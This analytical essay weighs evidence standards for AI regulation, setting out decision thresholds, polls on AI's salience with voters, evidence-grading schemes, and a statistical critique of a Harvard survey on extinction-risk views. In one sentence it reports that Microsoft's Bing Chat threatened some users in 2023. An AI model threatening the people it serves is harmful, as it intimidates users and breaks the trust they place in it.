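In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distrust the way people use the phrase "evidence-based". They think a high bar for evidence delays regulation and protects industry, and cite tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, and ask the reader to guess which is which.

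The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong, because Casper's team chose debates in which the doubters turned out to be mistaken. People have presumably made the same argument about alarms that proved unfounded, and any estimate of how often a call for more evidence is a stalling tactic would have to count those cases too. Hiscott (2025) makes much the same case as Casper's team for a general audience in *Smokescreen*, but admits another limit to the comparison. Some leaders of AI companies publicly stress the dangers of their own products, though she suspects this may be a way to win influence over the rules.

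Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they say that the existing evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on the causes. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and harms that have never happened leave no data. They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 28% on each flight.

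They also accuse an earlier article, published by Bommasani and 16 co-authors in 2024, of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the 17, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had roles at companies that regulation might affect, and the article didn't disclose those roles. A general note about unlisted affiliations was added later. The complaint was fair, and the *Science* article of 2025 does list such roles. An undisclosed interest is a reason to read an argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

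The two sides agree on a good deal. Bommasani says in the interview that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance, and partial evidence to suggest that science is uncertain. His *Science* article and Casper's article both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but say it is a reason to hurry with process regulation. The 2024 article they criticise proposed a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal".

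Both camps would therefore start with disclosure and testing. They mostly disagree about how much to require and how soon. Casper's team lists 15 measures, including registering advanced models with governments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one by February 2025, while the European Union had adopted nine. They describe the burden of registration as "practically negligible". That is plausible for filing a form, but less so for another measure on the list, an independent risk assessment of every advanced system.

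Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on possible American AI rules. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Tran's team says this conflicts with industry's own calls for evidence-based policymaking, and it is at least awkward for companies that make such calls. But a citation count doesn't measure the quality of an argument, and trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did.

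### Counting only studies that survive scrutiny

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, sets a much stricter standard. It argues that policy should rest on studies that have withstood wide criticism and replication. Peer review before publication is optional, because how other researchers judge a study afterwards matters more. Stories about the future, home-made forecasting models and benchmark scores used to infer other abilities do not meet this standard. The post supports cheap general preparation for crises, of the kind Finland has long practised, but holds that drastic action aimed at AI needs far more evidence than anyone has produced.

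One commenter argued that keeping the status quo is also a decision, that doing nothing isn't evidence-based either when good evidence is missing, and that limited evidence is still evidence. The commenter compared a share that will very likely return between 1% and 2% with one that will return between 0% and 10%. The second is more uncertain but, on any ordinary reading, the better buy. The author answered that without a minimum standard, anything can count as evidence, and that a creationist could use the same reasoning to demand action on intelligent design.

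Another participant suggested, as a rule of thumb, that an estimate ten times as uncertain as another should get a hundredth of the weight. Under partial pooling, an estimate's weight is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and SE is the estimate's standard error. The rule is approximately right when both standard errors are much larger than τ. But if one standard error is a tenth of τ and the other equals τ, the weights are 0.99 and 0.50, only a twofold difference. The doubters are right that uncertain estimates deserve a discount, but its size has to be worked out case by case.

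Requiring replication would also exclude nearly all research on current AI. Replication projects such as SCORE take years, while METR's first result on programmers soon went out of date. In Tran's comments, 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. A regulator who waited for each of those studies to be criticised and replicated would be regulating products that had left the market. This standard makes sense for a permanent and costly law, but little sense for a rule requiring companies to hand over data, because those data would allow the scrutiny to begin.

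### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

A rule from medicine explains much of this disagreement. Suppose a government is considering a measure that makes sense only if some claim about AI is true, and the claim has probability p. If the government acts and the claim is false, it loses A. If it ignores the claim and the claim is true, it loses B. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × B. Acting is better when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

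p > A/(A + B)

*The threshold model revisited* explains that two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, developed the original threshold model for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit to the sick is nine times its harm to the healthy. Under the model, doctors should give it once the probability of disease exceeds 10%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to the allocation of donor kidneys.

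The benefit B must be net of the measure's cost, because a government pays for a rule whether or not the claim behind it is true. For example, a government could respond in two ways to the claim that companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier (the figures here are invented). A warning notice would cost $2 million, could be dropped the next year, and would prevent $40 million of harm if the claim is true. A national age-verification system would cost $600 million, most of it spent before anyone could change course, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the claim is true.

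| | Warning notice | Age-verification system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on a false claim (A) | $2 million | $600 million |
| Cost of ignoring a true claim (B) | $38 million | $400 million |
| Probability needed, A/(A + B) | 5% | 60% |

If one in five tested ideas is true, a statistically significant result is about 35% likely to be right in a small study with 11% power and 80% likely in a large study with 80% power. The small study is strong enough to justify the notice but far too weak to justify the verification system, while the large study is strong enough for both. Two senators could agree about the quality of a study and still vote differently because they are considering different measures.

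The size of an effect matters as well as its existence. If the estimates of prevented harm came from published studies, and effects shrink on replication to about 40% of their published size, the notice would prevent $16 million of harm and its threshold would rise to 12.5%. The verification system would prevent $400 million of harm, less than it costs, so even certainty that chatbots have some effect on loneliness would not justify it.

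The strength of evidence needed to justify a rule depends on whether the rule can be reversed, even when its annual costs stay the same. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm a year if the claim behind it is true, and better evidence will settle whether it is true after one year. The table shows how probable the claim must be to justify acting now, counting costs over ten years.

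| | Government can stop the harm later | Harm lasts ten years unless stopped now |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can repeal the rule after a year** | 50% (A = 50, B = 50) | 9% (A = 50, B = 500) |
| **Rule lasts ten years** | 91% (A = 500, B = 50) | 50% (A = 500, B = 500) |

Opponents of early regulation tend to describe the cases in the bottom left of this table, and supporters those in the top right. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which favours regulation, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential risk now because the benefits of progress are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to act early. Where AI is tightly connected to other systems, the losses from delay often multiply, while those from early action only add up. For example,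 a harm that doubles every three months is 16 times as large after a year. Neither argument settles the question for AI in general, since some harms from AI spread that way and others don't.

The basic rule also leaves out the value of waiting. At a probability of 40%, the expected cost is $360 million (0.6 × 600) for building the verification system and $160 million (0.4 × 400) for ignoring the claim, so the government shouldn't build it yet. But research that settled the question quickly would be worth up to $160 million, because it would remove the risk of making the wrong choice. Bommasani's and Casper's disclosure rules are meant to produce that information. They are worth the money only if somebody reads the reports and is willing to act on them, and neither team says much about how to ensure this.

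### Where the rule breaks down

If advocates can make B as large as they like, the threshold falls towards zero and any frightening story justifies any law. The forum post's complaint about creationists is right on this point. Suppose ignoring a true warning of extinction is 1,000 times as bad as acting on a false one, which puts the threshold at about 0.1%. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is well above that, but the far lower estimates that Karger's team got from college graduates after mentioning lightning are below it. The case for a law shouldn't depend on which version of the question a pollster used.

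Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton whom Casper's team quotes, conclude that estimating such probabilities isn't meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Their objection is serious for extinction but weak for loneliness or lost jobs, where researchers can collect data. Even for extinction, a government that does nothing is behaving as if the probability were below the threshold. For cases like this, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same action is justified under each credible possibility. The warning notice is justified at 10%, 35% or 80%, but the verification system is justified only at 80%, so a government that can't narrow the range should hold off on the verification system.

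Legal systems that make these decisions take a similar approach in words. European Union law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that a measure is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Under that test, the regulator wins close cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) allows many kinds of evidence to inform p, including simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, the history of other industries and harms already observed.

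Officials probably don't follow the formula exactly, and neither do doctors. Djulbegovic's team gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases about lung clots and leukaemia and stated the threshold in the first version of each. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts, but a model that combined the formula with anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone. The sample is very small, and the result may not apply to legislators. Still, an official who expects to be blamed for a disaster but not for needless paperwork, or the reverse, has an obvious reason to act at a probability other than the threshold.

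### What citizens want and what AI does

Opinion polls can inform two parts of this calculation, which advocates often confuse. A and B depend on how much people mind the possible outcomes, such as a lost job, a slower cure, or a teenager who prefers a chatbot to friends. Citizens have authority over that, so a representative can reasonably count a majority's preference as a reason to act even if the majority has its facts wrong. The public has no special authority over p, the probability that AI will cause the outcome. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said that AI might threaten human survival. This is evidence that many voters would make some sacrifices to reduce the danger, but hardly evidence that the danger exists, since a frightening film could raise the figure without changing the risk.

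Surveys are the right method for claims about attitudes, such as whether patients will accept a diagnosis from a machine, though what people say they would do is an imperfect guide to what they do. People can also report their own experience well. A survey can establish that teenagers who use AI every day feel lonely more often, but the teenagers can't tell a pollster whether the AI caused it. Surveys of AI researchers about the probability of extinction provide some evidence, because the researchers have relevant knowledge, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

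A poll with a good sample and a fair question can be strong evidence that most of a politician's constituents want a policy. The same poll can be nearly worthless as evidence that a technology is harming them, because showing harm requires a comparison group.

### Following the public on a subject few people vote on

Even as a record of what people want, a poll deserves less weight when they haven't thought about the subject. AI was a minor issue for most voters in 2026. Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to choose the country's biggest issue from a list, and 1% chose AI, or 4% counting second choices. In an October AP-NORC poll, 35% called AI important to their vote and 85% said the same of the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The two figures for AI differ mostly because the first poll made people choose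 and the second let them call any number of issues important. In the November election, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* gives a different impression, reporting polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because only 2% in the Echelon poll made abortion their first or second choice, so an issue could rank above it and still be near the bottom of the list. Climate change, however, ranked above AI in the Echelon poll, at 6%.

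People who give AI little thought can still lean strongly one way. EconoTimes reports that in Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% called guardrails on AI important and 86% would accept slower development in return for independent safety standards. But they have no settled view of how to achieve this. In December, Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development but agreed very little about who should regulate it.

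The first argument for following public opinion is that it points in the same direction in polls by different organisations and in both parties. The Quinnipiac question also mentioned a cost, which many campaign polls leave out. The second argument is that a poll is one of the few ways ordinary people reach a regulator. Few people vote on this subject, so the organisations that care most about it face little opposition. Businesses were the largest group of commenters in Tran's collection, with 709 of the 2,664 comments. Before the analysis, her team had removed 10,452 short submissions as unlikely to contain much of substance, and about 80% of those came from individuals. That was sensible for a study of citations, but it suggests how little an ordinary person's paragraph counts in a process built around long documents.

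However, people may change an answer they gave on the spot once they think about it further. In the AIPI poll, support for slowing AI among the same respondents was 50% or 83%, depending on the question. Views on unfamiliar subjects are also easy to shift. In the Velez experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved the vote on basic income by 21 points. A law that rests on such opinions could lose its majority after one well-funded campaign. Low salience also means that few voters will reward a politician for passing the law or notice if it fails, which weakens the usual democratic check on bad legislation.

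The objections are convincing about the details of laws but much less so about their general direction. Wording can move a poll result from 50% to 83%, but it has not turned a majority for caution into a majority for speed in any of the polls discussed here. A legislator can treat the public's wish for some restraint on AI as established, and can use it to justify giving more weight to harm than to delay. Most people have no considered opinion on whether restraint should mean licensing, audits, liability or a ban on companion apps, so a poll that reports one mostly reflects how its questions were worded.

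Public opinion deserves more weight when a decision affects people where they live. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building an AI data center in their community, and Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. These respondents were judging local noise, land and electricity bills, which most of them can picture far better than an independent safety standard.

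## Standards for weighing a study, applied to a survey of 89 people

The threshold rule sets how probable a claim must be before a government measure is worthwhile. Somebody still has to judge how probable a particular study makes the claim. Doctors, pollsters and psychologists have written rules for such judgements, but each set leaves out something that matters for research on AI.

### What the existing schemes miss

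Medicine's main scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), in which reviewers rate the evidence on a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version. Reviewers start randomised trials at high and non-randomised studies at low, because people who get a treatment without random assignment may differ from those who don't get it. They then lower the rating for flaws in how researchers ran the studies, for imprecise or inconsistent results, for a mismatch between the people or outcomes studied and those in question, and for signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise the rating of a rigorous non-randomised study if the effect is large or grows with the dose.

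Under GRADE, studies with no untreated group almost always receive a rating of very low certainty, which means the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that hardly ever happen without the treatment. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had outpatient colonoscopies, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels seldom perforate in a given month otherwise, so the researchers could attribute the perforations to the procedure without a comparison group.

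GRADE covers the effects of treatments, so it doesn't help in judging an estimate of how many people hold an opinion. Its users also rate a body of studies together, while an advocate usually cites one. Reviewers also differ in how strict they are. Guyatt's team describe three reviews that called a study high-risk if it had one bad item, two out of seven, and three out of eight, respectively. They consider any threshold above two questionable, and doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number.

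In 2020 a team of psychologists, worried by colleagues' confident advice about COVID-19, proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", modelled on NASA's scale for new technology. At level 1, researchers define the problem with the people who would have to act on the answer. By level 3 they have reviewed the existing studies, and at level 6 they have estimated the effect in a pilot sample. Levels 7 and 8 test whether the effect varies across low-stakes and then higher-stakes settings, and at level 9 officials can apply the finding in a real crisis. The team regarded advice at level 3 or below as an educated guess.

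The levels measure how far a finding has progressed from the laboratory to practical use. They suit an intervention such as a warning label on a chatbot, but not a poll, which has no intervention to pilot. A finding about one version of a chatbot would also probably be out of date before it reached level 7.

The proposal drew two critical replies. In *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments wrote that policymakers often have to act and cannot wait until they are confident, as NASA can before a launch. In this researcher's experience, even the best policymakers do not want a nine-point scale. Białek, Kowal and colleagues argue in *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* that officials will act on intuition if scientists keep quiet, so weak evidence should be compared with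 intuition. They add that a failed intervention will rarely backfire, because across 194 replications in psychology, significant results in the original direction outnumbered reversals by 25 to 1.

The comparison with intuition is a good argument, but the reassurance about harm is weaker because the ratio in SCORE was only about 5 to 1. A later check on the pandemic advice partly supports each side. In *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 recommendations that behavioural scientists had published in April 2020. Their 72 reviewers assessed 747 articles and reported finding evidence on 18 of the 19. Some of it was unfavourable. Messages that stressed protecting others, or the benefit to the reader, had no effect. The median study of human participants had 1,699 people, so good evidence was possible, but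 it came too late for the first decisions. Several people who made the recommendations also co-wrote the review.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June 2026, lists what members must publish with a result, including the sponsor, the exact wording of each question and anything before it that might influence the answer, how people entered the sample, the dates, the weighting, and the checks for bots and careless respondents. Members who surveyed volunteers may publish a margin of error only if they explain the model behind it. Members must also say whether AI generated any of the answers, and may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey".

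AAPOR puts subgroup sizes on a second list, of items that members must supply within 30 days if asked. A journalist reporting a claim about young voters on the day of release may therefore not know how many young voters were surveyed. The larger gap is that a bad study can satisfy every rule, for example by fully disclosing a loaded question. The code also doesn't require researchers to say which analyses they planned and which they thought of afterwards.

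The best criteria for judging claims about subgroups also come from medicine. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) reduced 36 candidate criteria to five questions for a randomised trial. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? Did earlier evidence support it? Does a test of the interaction make chance an unlikely explanation? Did they try only a few ways of dividing people, or allow for the number they tried? If they divided people by a continuous variable such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? The user then rates the credibility of the difference from very low to high, where very low means roughly a less than 25% chance that it is real.

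The instrument, known as ICEMAN, has limits that its developers acknowledge. They call its p-value thresholds (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005) arbitrary and warn that it may not suit groups that researchers identified only after treatment began. They also did not design it for claims that groups do not differ, such as "across party lines", which is very common in polling on AI.

### Seven questions

*Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review covering health and social policy, counted 17 schemes, which used 13 different criteria in total, and found few signs that anyone had developed them rigorously. This section adds another list because legislators, their staff and journalists have a different task from a medical reviewer. They have one study, usually a press release about it, and perhaps half an hour to assess a claim about a percentage, a cause, a gap between groups or the absence of an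 effect. The questions below combine parts of the four schemes with the statistical points that matter most for surveys and small experiments.

| Question | What to look for | What a bad answer does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What kind of claim is it? | Whether the design can support a percentage, a cause, a group difference or an absence of effect | Ends the inquiry, for that claim |
| 2. Who answered? | How people came to take part and how many did not | Limits it to people like those who answered |
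| 3. What were they asked? | Exact wording, the options, and what came just before | Limits it to that wording |
| 4. How precise is the result? | The interval for the exact quantity claimed, such as the gap between two groups | Leaves only a direction, or nothing |
| 5. Did the researchers plan the analysis? | A dated plan, or at least a count of the analyses they tried | Calls for a heavy discount |
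| 6. Has anyone found it again? | An independent repeat or, failing that, similar studies | Leaves roughly even odds that a repeat would succeed |
| 7. How far is it from the decision? | The gap between what researchers measured and what the law would change | Moves the claim to a smaller decision |

The order matters because a good answer further down cannot make up for a bad one near the top. A preregistered poll of 5,000 people, repeated every year, can't show that chatbots cause loneliness. Precision comes fourth because a narrow confidence interval doesn't help if the survey sampled the wrong people. The first four questions also take the least time, since the answers should be in the paper or the pollster's methods statement. The fifth and sixth take some searching.

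The answers lead to one of three uses. A study is a lead for further research if its design could have shown the claim to be false but its results did not. Small, unplanned and unrepeated studies can all qualify. A study can support a claim alongside other evidence if the first four answers are sound and at least one independent source points the same way. A study needs good answers to all seven questions to be the basis for a decision, although a large sample, preregistration and a result far beyond the significance threshold can together make up for the lack of a repeat. A government may still reasonably act on a lead when the measure is cheap and easy to reverse.

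These uses apply to individual claims, so one study can have several uses. This is the main difference from ratings of a whole study or policy, such as the star system described in Columbia Public Health's *Scientists Introduce Rating System to Assess Quality of Evidence for Policy*. The system's developers imagine officials reading in a cover note that an approach has three stars, meaning it may be useful but needs more testing.

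### An evening at the Harvard Science Center

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could answer an anonymous poll on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

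Of 89 people who took both polls, 29 raised their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The share agreeing that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like the one they studied can meaningfully shift how people, particularly newcomers to the subject, see the risk.

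The paper makes all four kinds of claim. It gives percentages, attributes a change to the event, describes different reactions among newcomers and experts, and reports no significant difference between academics and everyone else. This makes it a good test of the seven questions, whose answers differ widely from claim to claim.

#### Who was in the room

The first poll had 129 respondents and the second had 113. The 89 people who took both were about half the audience, a respectable sample of it. If they were a random half, a percentage near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. But they may not have been random, because 40 people answered only the first poll, and some of them may have disliked the talk and left, or lost interest. If all 40 kept their original view, the share who moved up would fall from 33% to 22%.

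The 89 respondents are close to useless as a sample of any other group, and Kestin and Soares say that self-selection is likely. The organisers mainly advertised the event to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and subscribers to a bookshop's mailing list. Harvard's announcement asked how a machine superintelligence could wipe out our entire species, so those who came knew the topic. Only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates, and 13 were retired. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, ten times the 5% median of the AI researchers in Grace's survey.

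Kestin and Soares list reasons for that difference, including self-selection and the two years between the surveys. They are less careful about the priority question. They note that 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and suggest that their own 96% fits the idea that concern has grown as AI has advanced. It fits equally well with the idea that concerned people go to talks about extinction. The two earlier polls don't support the idea of growing concern either, because the later one found much less agreement.

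#### What they were asked

The probability question came from Grace's survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". A campaigner who quotes the 70% without that condition changes its meaning.

Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". Four of the seven began at 40% or higher, and the middle one, 40–60%, was described as "roughly a coin flip", which makes it an easy choice for anyone who doesn't know. Answer formats matter for this question. In a poll of Americans described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people who chose from buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who typed a number or moved a slider. The poll's organisers suspect that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard ranges may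 have had the opposite effect.

The ranges also inflate the headline figure. Kestin and Soares turned each range into its midpoint, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer when the answers are put in order. If 44 people had been at 60% or above before the talk and 45 afterwards, one person would have raised the median by 20 points. The mean is a better summary because it uses everybody's answer, and it rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

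#### No control group

The AI Impacts poll suggests that the talk, unlike the colonoscopy, needs a comparison group, even though few people revise their view of human extinction in any given hour. About 500 people in the poll's main round gave a probability, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a probability again. Twenty per cent went up, 15% went down and the average rose by about 1.3 points. One of the eleven was a dummy about AI contributing to music production, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling, and its results looked much like those for the others. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, but it shows that many people change their answer simply because someone asks twice.

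Changes of that kind should go in both directions. At Harvard, 29 went one way and 6 the other, so something about the evening must explain the imbalance. The arguments may explain it, and so may social pressure, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks everyone will die can easily guess which answer he hopes for when they see the same question again. Anonymity reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, and the speaker was also one of the two people analysing the answers.

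As evidence that people really changed their minds, Kestin and Soares cite a correlation of 0.29 between raising one's estimate and becoming more confident. But people who go along with the group may well report more confidence too. Better evidence for a real change of mind is that people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, although everyone sat through the same event and felt the same pressure. However, newcomers probably have weaker views and give way more easily, which could also explain the difference.

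A control group would have distinguished some of these explanations. The organisers could have randomly put half the people who wanted to attend on a waiting list for a repeat the following week, and polled that half twice, an hour apart. If 15% of the waiting group raised their estimates just from being asked again, distinguishing that from the 33% at Harvard with 80% power would take about 85 people in each group. The hall would not have had to be much larger. Giving the waiting group a talk on another AI subject by a speaker with an obvious opinion would also have tested for social pressure.

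#### From 3,734 to 590

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for the shift. Among people who changed their answer, their data are 3,734 times more probable if the true share going up was 29 out of 35 (83%) than if going up and going down were equally likely. The 83% is exactly the share observed in the survey.

Kestin and Soares say that they used the best-fitting hypothesis, but few readers will see how much this choice inflates the result. Nobody could have named 83% before counting. A ratio of this type can never favour the null. If 18 people had gone up and 17 down, the ratio would still have been 1.01 to 1 in favour of a shift.

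A Bayes factor avoids this by averaging over all the shares that might have been true. Suppose that every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. Then each possible count of people going up, from 0 to 35, was equally likely too, and the chance of getting exactly 29 was 1 in 36. If up and down are equally likely, the chance of exactly 29 is:

C(35, 29) / 2³⁵ = 1,623,160 / 34,359,738,368, or about 1 in 21,000

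Dividing the first chance by the second gives about 590. With 18 up and 17 down, the same method would have favoured no shift by almost five to one. Here are the results for the groups in the paper, which rest on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Down | Reported ratio | Averaged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | 512 | 51 |
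| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 4.5 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Everyone, including one person who knew nothing | 89 | 29 | 6 | 3,734 | 590 |

If a reader expected that a talk like this could only push people up, they might average over just the shares above 50%, which would roughly double the 590. On any reasonable assumption, the evidence is very strong that the group as a whole shifted upward rather than moving by chance. But persuasion and social pressure both predict more people going up than down, so the 590 hardly helps distinguish them.

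The evidence for the middle two groups is modest, and for experts there is practically none. Two of the ten experts went down and none went up. The chance of both going down by luck is 1 in 4. Under the averaged hypothesis, which makes none, one or two going up equally likely, the chance is 1 in 3. The data therefore favour that hypothesis by a factor of only 1.3. Kestin and Soares rightly call the experts' movement weak evidence and tentative, but they also put it in the abstract, call it a "reversal", and suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate that language models learn from human data. Two people are too few to need an explanation. The absence of upward moves also means little, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and only 22% went up in the group that knew a great deal.

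#### Newcomers, and a question asked too late

The difference between newcomers and well-read attendees looks much better supported. Sixty per cent of those with little familiarity went up, against 22% of those with a great deal, a gap of 38 percentage points with an interval of about 10 to 67. The correlation between familiarity and the size of the shift is −0.38 (p < 0.001). This passes the test for chance in the criteria of Schandelmaier and colleagues. Kestin and Soares report no prediction made in advance, but they evidently meant to look at familiarity, because they wrote a question about it.

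The researchers asked about prior knowledge only in the second poll, after the talk, and a talk can change how much people think they knew before it. Someone who found the arguments new and alarming might decide afterwards that they had known little, while someone unmoved might decide that they had heard it all before. That would produce the pattern in the table even if real prior knowledge made no difference. ICEMAN's developers say their instrument may not be suitable in this situation. Asking the question in the first poll would have avoided this problem.

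#### No difference between academics and others

Kestin and Soares found no significant differences between the 25 attendees from academia and the 64 others, on any measure. With groups of those sizes, the minimum detectable effect is:

2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/64) = 0.66

The survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more on an evenly split yes-or-no question. It would have missed a gap of 0.5 standard deviations about 44% of the time and a gap of 0.3 about 75% of the time. Reliably detecting a small gap of 0.2 would take about 970 respondents with the same mix of people. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether academics respond to these arguments differently.

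#### Similar events and the distance to a law

Nobody has repeated the Harvard survey, and the nearest comparisons disagree. In an early round of the AI Impacts poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their probability and 7 raised it. In June 2023 an audience voted before and after a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing towards the no side. According to a forum post, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% had begun on the yes side, and 92% had said they were willing to change their minds. At Harvard, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, but there was no opponent on stage. A sensible guess from these three results is that people move towards a case when they hear it from an advocate, and that a real opponent can cancel or reverse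 the movement.

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting people to act. This doesn't contradict the Harvard result. The test's respondents compared short messages, while the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. A person can also raise their estimate of the probability of extinction by 20 points without writing to a representative.

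The survey is far from showing support for a particular law. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares wants to stop the development of advanced AI, either by ending the research or by locking down the computing power it needs. The poll had no question about either. Someone who agrees that the risk should be "a global priority" might want a treaty, a research budget or only a UN committee. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), which announces a second event the next day, says that people have cited the book in Congress and the House of Lords. A legislator who hears that 96% of a Harvard audience wants action should also know that 93% wanted it when they arrived, a difference of two people.

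The claims in the paper therefore deserve different uses:

| Claim | Use |
|---|---|
| Those who answered both polls gave higher estimates straight after the event | Basis for saying so, about this audience |
| Something about the event caused the rise | Support, alongside controlled experiments on persuasion |
| The arguments caused it, and not social pressure | Lead |
| Newcomers moved more than people who knew the subject | Lead |
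| Experts moved the other way | None |
| Academics and others reacted alike | None |
| The public sees a high risk of extinction, or wants a halt | None |

An organisation that gives talks could sensibly use the first four when planning its next one, and could easily add a waiting list to that talk. Kestin and Soares deserve credit for making their paper easier to criticise by printing their questions, their counts and most of these caveats, including the warning that one event with one speaker may not generalise.

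### Objections to checklists

One objection is that checklists turn into box-ticking. In a letter replying to Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues' *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), a reader complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. The Harvard survey could gain credibility in a similar way, because it would tick most of the boxes on AAPOR's list despite having no control group and a highly unusual audience.

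The best protection is to have no score. Happier Lives Institute's *Quality of evidence* (2023) describes how the charity evaluator uses the GRADE criteria without adding up points or applying strict cut-offs. The institute expects reasonable people to disagree about the result, as long as the reasons are clear. With the seven questions, a bad answer to the first rules out the study as evidence for that claim, however good the other answers are. Raters will still disagree. Guyatt's team report that reviewers using one well-known tool for judging bias in trials often reach different ratings, and nobody has tested the seven questions. If raters write a sentence explaining each answer, a second reader can at least find where they disagree.

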